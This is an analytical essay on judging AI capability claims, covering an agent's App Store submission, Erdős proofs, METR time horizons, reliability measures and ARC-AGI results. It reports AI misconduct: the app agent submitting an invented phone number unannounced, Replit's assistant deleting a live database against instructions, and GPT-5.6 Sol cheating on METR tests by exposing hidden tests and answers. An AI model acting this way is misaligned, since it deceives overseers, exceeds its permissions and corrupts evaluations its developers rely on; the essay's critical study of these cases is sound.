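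The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setting up the computer and accounts had taken the researchers about eight hours, but someone submitting a hundred apps would need to do that only once. The researchers therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing the results.

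People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. The records also show that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with the login details. Nobody noticed the invented number during the run. The app has a sound switch that does nothing.

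The experiment showed that an agent can publish an app with very little help, but the agent also submitted false information to a company without telling anyone. Someone who saw only Apple's approval would have known about the success but not the false information. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success under favourable conditions is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment does not show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection.

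### What a solved problem proves

If a system has done a task once, without luck or copying, then the task is possible with that set-up and at that cost, however many failures there are elsewhere. Mathematics offers unusually clear examples because a program can check a proof.

Thomas Bloom keeps a website about the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and he chose 68 open conjectures for Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

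Astra also disproved an Erdős conjecture from 1931, but the solution cost $405, which was over the budget, so it does not count towards the score. The researchers had metered Astra's spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published the real ones, and they corrected the result afterwards. A budget rule can exclude a historically interesting result from the score. This is acceptable for the sake of treating all the models alike, as long as the researchers also report the result.

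They did so along with a series of less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. Over all attempts, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports, Astra solved five of the 68 at a total cost of more than $220,000. The successful attempts themselves were cheap, at between $47 and $1,384 each. What a solution costs therefore depends on who is paying:

- In the official run, about $20,000 bought two solutions, or $10,000 each.
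- Over all attempts, each of the five solutions cost more than $44,000, because the total includes the failures.
- Somebody who already knew that Astra could solve problem 74 would expect to pay less than $300, since it succeeded in six attempts out of six.

The third figure applies to repeating a known success, while the first two are better guides to the cost of finding a new one. Announcements of breakthroughs tend to lead readers to use the third figure even when they want to know about new problems.

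The failures in this test are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, two to five on each, and none succeeded. But three independent failures on one problem are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as high as 63%, and on each of two of its five problems, Astra succeeded in only one of three attempts. The models may also have found arguments that they could not write in Lean within the budget. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

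Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Anyone who had concluded in September that the other 63 were beyond AI would soon have been wrong about several.

### How a success can mislead

The condition "without luck or copying" matters because a model may have seen the test questions, or close paraphrases of them, during training. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Simone Balloccu and colleagues, who audited 255 studies and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models within a year. Open problems are a good defence against copying because they have no complete solution to copy. This defence weakens each time someone publishes a solution, and when Epoch tests later models, it plans to leave out problems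 solved before a model's training ended.

Human help can also make a system look more independent than it was. Sumner was open about how closely he had supervised the Bun rewrite, but many accounts of AI mathematics disclose less. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Terence Tao complained that announcements often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the guidance that mathematicians gave. An expert's guidance doesn't make a proof any less true, but the proof is then evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. A forecaster who treats it as the model's own work will overestimate what a user without that expertise can do with the model.

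Tao's other complaint was that "Successes are announced and failures are not." On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged that it had also failed on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not say how many. Ten successes in 12 attempts would give mathematicians good reason to try the model on their own problems. Ten in 1,000 would still be remarkable, but a mathematician with one particular problem would have little reason to expect an answer.

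Reporting only successes hides a system's failures, just as sharing only embarrassing screenshots hides its successes. The remedy for both is to fix the questions in advance and report every result. But a correct proof does show that the system can produce one, even if unreported failures hide how often it does, whereas a screenshot of a failure does not show that the system always fails. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, therefore does not need to know OpenAI's success rate to be right that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done", as he told Quanta Magazine.

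Selective reporting can also distort comparisons between models. After OpenAI revealed which ten problems Astra had solved, people gave some of them to other models. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of those results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Part of Astra's apparent lead came from OpenAI's decision to try the problems on it. But knowing that a solution is within reach is a hint, so these later successes do not show that the older models would have found the proof first.

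Finally, a system can pass a test without doing the task. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice test does not penalise wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will score better on medical questions of this kind, although a doctor would want it to admit uncertainty. Agents that write code can pass in more ways. In a Lean test, an agent might redefine a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivially true, prove a different theorem that resembles it, or switch off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against all three by checking each proof in a sealed environment against their own copy of the problem. A success is stronger evidence when the testers take such precautions and explain them.

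### Good engineering and rejected research

Few kinds of work have a checker as strict as Lean. When no program can check the result, researchers sometimes test models by submitting AI-written papers to academic conferences, whose reviewers do not know who wrote them. But models produce papers cheaply, so a company can submit many and report only those accepted. Reviewers' decisions also vary. When two committees judged the same papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

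Kirgis and colleagues found two teams with unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each team's research question to an agent, and asked members of the teams to review the agent's paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when changes in tabular data make a model's predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate allowance for experiments.

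The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final draft.

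The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, close to those the human teams had started from. They then tested the ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, gave up within hours, and wrote up the negative results as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that none exist. An AI reviewer built into the harness rejected every draft, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

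A lack of resources is therefore a poor explanation. The harness might still explain the mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. That agent found better data, but it ran out of money in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approach and might have disliked any other. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human ones, which suggests that the faults were real. Kirgis and colleagues have published the expert reviews so that others can check their judgement, and they plan to repeat the work with stronger models.

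Much the same group ran the App Store experiment with the same general-purpose harness and an older Claude model, and the agent succeeded. The difference in outcome probably comes from the kind of work. Apple publishes its requirements, and an applicant who misses one can fix the problem and resubmit. The research agents had to judge which idea deserved another week, and no list of requirements could have settled that. The app is good evidence that agents can handle other jobs with explicit requirements, even long and tedious ones, but it is weaker evidence about work in which somebody first has to decide what is worth doing.

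## From a success rate to a prediction: long tasks, repeated attempts and checking

On two of the Erdős problems that it solved, GPT-6 Astra found a proof in only one of three attempts. That is good enough for a mathematician, because Lean rejects the failures and one correct proof settles the question. But an agent with the same success rate would almost certainly fail to issue a hundred correct refunds in a row. To turn a success rate into a prediction, we need to know whether one success is enough or every attempt has to succeed, and whether anyone can tell a success from a failure.

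### Long tasks

Suppose that a job has n steps, that a system gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the system finishes the job with probability

pⁿ

A system that is right 95% of the time at each step completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 82% of such jobs. A sceptic can use this calculation to show that a system with impressive accuracy may still fail at most long jobs, and an optimist can use it to show how much a small improvement helps. The chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%, so a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes can manage jobs ten times as long.

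Agents seem to have particular trouble with long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, observes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require.

Few jobs are as unforgiving as the formula assumes, because a worker who notices a mistake can usually go back. Suppose that an agent notices a share c of its mistakes, and repeats the step whenever it notices one. Each step then ends correctly with probability

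q = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

If p is 95% and the agent notices 90% of its mistakes, q is about 99.5%, and the agent completes 90% of its 20-step jobs instead of 36%. If it notices only half of its mistakes, it completes 59%. In the Bun rewrite, the automatic tests kept c high.

Going back doesn't help if the damage is permanent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention that Replit's programming assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Repeating a step is also useless if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

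### Several attempts at one task

When one success is enough and a perfect checker can pick it out, the chance of getting it within k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. When all the attempts have to succeed, the chance is

pass^k = pᵏ

For the same system and ten attempts, this is about six in a million. Someone searching for a proof can rely on the first formula, as can an attacker whose failed attempts don't risk detection. The second formula fits a company much better if its agent answers customers without supervision.

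Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators who demonstrate a best case also report the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, where they can afford to. They add that with only a few runs per agent, the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two agents.

### When the same tasks fail every time

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the tasks in a test and never solves the other 70%. It solves 30% of them on the first attempt and no more after ten. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen task on all ten attempts is also 30%, rather than the six in a million that independent attempts would give. Compared with independent failures, correlated failures are therefore worse for someone who needs only one success but better for someone who needs every attempt to succeed.

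Real models are somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares three imaginary models that all succeed on half of their first attempts. The second resembles GPT-5, assuming that each attempt at a task with mixed results has an even chance of success.

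| How the model reaches 50% | At least one success in ten attempts | Ten successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| It always solves a third, never solves a third, and tosses a coin on the rest | 67% | 33% |
| It always solves half and never solves the other half | 50% | 50% |

A buyer cannot tell these models apart from a single score, but could by running each task several times. The third model would suit an office whose tasks recur, because the staff could learn which half to give it. The first would suit someone with a hard problem and a good way of checking answers.

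### Checkers that make mistakes

Pass@k also assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose that a model is right 30% of the time, and that the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If the user takes the first answer that the checker accepts, the chance that it is right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With f at 10%, this is 81%. Ten attempts almost always produce an accepted answer, but the user gets a right answer about 80% of the time instead of 97%, and most of the other times gets a wrong one. More attempts cannot raise the figure above 81%.

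The problem is worse for harder tasks. If the model is right only 1% of the time, only 9% of the answers the same checker accepts are right. A checker that works well enough for routine questions can therefore be nearly useless for hard problems, where people most want to make many attempts.

Having a person check the model's answers takes time, which reduces the savings from using the model. A second copy of the model could do the checking instead, but it may make the same mistakes. If the copies also miss that the car has to be at the car wash, they will all accept the advice to walk, however many are used.

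### Accuracy and reliability since 2024

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, wanted to know whether agents have become more dependable as their scores have risen. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided it into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs end in the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
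- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study does not cover GPT-6 Astra. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, tried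 five rewordings of each request, and in separate runs made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

To measure whether results repeat, they calculate the share of successes s for each task and average

(2s − 1)²

over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from ability. Their measure therefore differs from the ordinary idea of a reliable worker, who has to succeed as well.

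Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents coped well with a broken tool but did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

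The overall score makes the lack of progress look more general than it was. It leaves out safety, where the newest models broke far fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that an average cannot hide rare disasters. Most models were already close to the maximum for coping with faults and changed formats, so they had little room to improve. Two ninths of the score depends on whether an agent follows the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which matters to an auditor but hardly to a customer who just wants the correct refund. The agents' confidence also matched their success rates more closely than before. On GAIA, however, it did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, which is what someone needs to decide which answers to check.

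The results on repeated runs are harder to dismiss, although they come from only two benchmarks with one harness each. The version that Rabanser and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation that readers had found in an earlier preprint, so any consistency figures quoted should come from the later version.

A user can't choose between agents on a consistency score alone, even if the score is correct. If one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, while another has a 90% chance of solving any given task, the first scores a perfect 1 for consistency and the second only 0.64. Most people would prefer the second, but the first is more likely to get a randomly chosen task right ten times in a row (50% against 35%).

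### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's success rate as a length of task, and it has become one of the most cited measures of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

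P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. A model with that horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, according to METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, and pass^k would then be the right formula for the chance of getting them all correct.

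On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80% success. Depending on which figure they quote, people can say that the model does half a day's work or half an hour's.

If the model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, as in the simplest version of chained steps, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is much shorter, which suggests that the time a person needs is only a rough guide to what the model finds difficult. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, which fits the finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others.

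All these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) reported in March that it had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in each direction. The original set was even smaller, with just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing, according to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*.

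The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with code written mostly by AI. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore safer for comparing models over time than for deciding how long a task to give one of them.

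### The dispute over the 50% bar

Gary Marcus objects to METR's choice of 50% as the headline success rate. His objection is understandable, since hardly anyone would keep an accountant who got half of their tax returns wrong. METR's note on limitations accepts part of this criticism. Its author, who co-wrote the original paper on time horizons, says that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes would be serious and hard to detect.

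METR doesn't use a much higher bar mainly because nobody could measure it accurately with the tasks available. The note estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Even solving all 300 would only just establish a 99% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to conclude that the model's 99% horizon was zero.

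The existing curve can't supply the answer either. The curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons, if extended, reaches a 99% success rate for tasks of about seven seconds. This figure is an artefact of the method, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and results on long tasks therefore affect its estimates for short ones. According to the note, a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon.

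*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains a further ambiguity in the 80% figure. It could mean the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. Some tasks are far harder than average, and they pull the second success rate down. The post argues that METR roughly computes the first and that its 80% horizons are about ten times too long for someone who wants the second. The two definitions agree at 50%, which is a point in favour of METR's choice of that threshold.

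METR also argues that the choice of success threshold hardly affects the trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But the threshold does affect predicted dates. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. At the long-run pace in METR's note, one doubling every six to seven months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length roughly two years after reaching 50%. The delay would be shorter at the faster pace of recent models. METR gives good reasons for using 50% to track progress, but Marcus is right that it is the wrong threshold for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised.

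OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed in its own work, rather than on a benchmark. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

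For 80% success, the tasks have to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Some of this gap arises because METR uses the times of people who are new to each project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which he attributes to the messiness of real work.

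### Three scores for one model

METR marks its tasks automatically, so its results also depend on the checker. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model submitted intermediate work containing code to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

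| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR warns that none of these numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

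Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. A customer who wants a working program gets nothing from one that passes only because the model read the answers, so counting cheating as success would mislead most buyers. Counting it as failure can understate what the model can do without cheating. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that looks up the answer was not trying to do the task, so its cheating is no evidence that it would have failed. That is a reason to leave those attempts out, but when METR did so, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A tester could fix the bugs that allowed the cheating and run the tasks again, though a model that is good at finding bugs may find new ones.

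### Work without an answer key

Some work has no automatic checker for a model to exploit. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

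In one of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A hundred attempts will not help if a model has no chance of producing a useful design, and even if it would occasionally produce one, an expert still has to read the other designs to find it.

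## Whether easy failures disappear and best results become ordinary

In METR's new tasks, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. Someone who judges AI mainly by its failures might expect this to continue for years, while someone who judges it mainly by its successes might expect models to catch up within a release or two. People have long made both kinds of forecast about AI, and we can now check some of them.

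### Puzzles that people can solve

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. This takes some thought but no special knowledge. The foundation tested about 400 members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The average person scored 66%, according to the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*.

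In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as noise, so this was effectively zero. Kamradt told Scientific American that the puzzles showed that models could pass graduate exams but lacked a human's ability to generalise. By February 2026 the best score was 84.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

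As with chess scores, some of the rise could come from training on this kind of puzzle, but the ARC Prize Foundation thinks a more general change also contributed. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it credits the rise mainly to models that reason at length before they answer. Models that answer immediately still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, the easier set from 2019, although companies had spent years making them larger and training them on more text.

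There is also evidence that models have been trained on similar puzzles. A model receives the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its working, although their prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained the colours. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC material. A company could go further by asking a model to invent millions of such puzzles, checking its solutions with a program, and training it on the successful ones. Chollet and colleagues cannot tell whether anyone did this deliberately or how much it helped. They also describe a network with only 7 million parameters that scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised methods can therefore solve some of these puzzles without general ability, though this one fell far short of the best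 scores on the newer ARC-AGI-2.

Other failures went away for other reasons. At the end of 2024, the best system completed 24.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer work such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the best result a year later at 72.6%. Companies were also training models to operate computers, so the improvement probably came from both general progress and practice. A model that reasoned for several minutes solved Piper's chess puzzle, and it probably hadn't been trained on the answer, because she had kept the puzzle private. A short program is enough to count letters. Many models still get the car-wash question wrong.

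### New failures

In March 2026, a month after the 84.6% result, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. People could solve all of them, but leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong for two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often saw what a single action did but did not work out the general rule. They also mistook a new game for one they knew from training. They sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked, so the success did not help them later.

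GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked at the time whether the low scores might be an artefact that would disappear once models had better memory or a better grasp of unfamiliar games. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything in the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and also beat every earlier model by a wide margin in the Standard harness.

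ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. In the more helpful harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation acknowledges that this prediction was wrong for leading models, though it still holds for methods that try moves blindly.

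The table shows that a model's score on the grid puzzles is a poor predictor of its score on the games. GPT-6's result on the games comes from the more helpful harness.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 (grids) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
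| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October 2026 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.55% |

A model could do better than the average person on the grids and still be nearly helpless in a simple game, as sceptics would expect if success on one test does not carry over to others. But anyone who took the games as proof of a lasting limit had to give up that view within six months.

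Chollet proposed a more durable criterion in December 2024, saying we will know that artificial general intelligence has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Solving one test does not meet this criterion, and *Humanity's First Exam* showed in November 2026 that people could still find such tasks. But they had to search for them, and even then the best models rarely failed on a single attempt. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. Few people could pass those either, which may be a sign that good puzzles of the old kind are running out.

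### How soon a best result becomes cheap

A result that needs a huge budget may matter little to most users until the price falls. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the price on ARC-AGI-1 fell nearly 400-fold in about a year, from about $4,500 per puzzle for an early o3 result to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88.

Late in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% with a harness that made the model check and revise its answers, but the cost rose to $31 per puzzle, or roughly $131 for each additional puzzle solved. By the end of July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both from their companies' faster and cheaper lines, scored 60.4% and 61.4%. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 84.6% in August, matching the best result of six months earlier.

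Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually trail the leading models, by about four months in 2026 according to Epoch AI. The delay can be longer on a particular test. DeepSeek's October model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, still below the best score from February. The gap is even wider on the games, where Google and Anthropic had models above 97% within about ten weeks of Astra's result, but the small models in the table had made almost no progress.

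Even the leading models' success on the games was expensive by human standards. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, or at least $128 per game, since the whole series has only 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Falling prices per token can also be misleading, because newer models often use many more tokens to finish a job. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Even if the price per token fell by 99%, a user who switched to Deep Think would pay about 14 times as much for that puzzle. The cost that matters to a buyer is the cost per correct answer, including failed attempts and checking.

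Even a cheap result may not be ordinary if few people use the system that produces it. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried its reasoning mode. Chollet and colleagues expected existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even among businesses.

### Self-driving cars and radiologists

People who forecast from impressive demonstrations have made some famous mistakes. In the 2010s, many car industry executives and engineers promised that driverless cars would soon be everywhere. General Motors has since shut down its driverless-taxi business, Cruise. Other companies carry passengers without a driver in several cities, so the forecasters were right that driverless cars could work, but most cars still need a person at the wheel.

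Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driving software also improves through practice, since better software can drive in more places and so collect more data. But every round of practice has to be safe for other people on the road, and this process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call the problem a gap between capability and reliability, and they argue that it also holds back AI agents in jobs such as customer service, where mistakes are less serious than on the road but still matter.

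A simple calculation shows why a good demonstration says so little about safety. If a car drives n miles without a fatal accident, the highest death rate that is still plausible, at the 95% confidence level, is about

3 / n

American roads have roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven. A faultless trip across a city is very little evidence that a fleet of cars is at least that safe, because the fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show it by driving alone.

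In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that software would do better than them within five years. A decade later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton was extrapolating from rapid progress in image recognition. Even if he had been right about the images, his advice to stop training radiologists would not have followed, because they also decide which scans patients need, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out some procedures.

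Medical software can also fail at the task it was built for. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate when Epic tested it on hospital records, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The old records contained this information, but a doctor who needs a warning has not yet recognised the sepsis, so the test gave the tool an advantage it could not have in a hospital.

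These cases are a good reason to distrust predictions of when AI will do work in which mistakes are dangerous. They are weaker evidence about programming or mathematics, where a system can fail thousands of times in private and a program can check the result.

### Forecasts with numbers

Anecdotes about wrong forecasts are selected in the same way as screenshots of wrong answers, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Surveys that record many forecasts in advance are a fairer test.

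The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. At the end of 2025, it asked how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

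A reader's comment below the article points out that the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, so GPT-5.2's score means that it solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the total number of problems solved by only two. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but this result is an unreliable measure of how much. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

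A more optimistic group made more accurate forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the year ahead, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores in the table include the results OpenAI had announced for o3.

| What they forecast | Start | Median forecast | Result |
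|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
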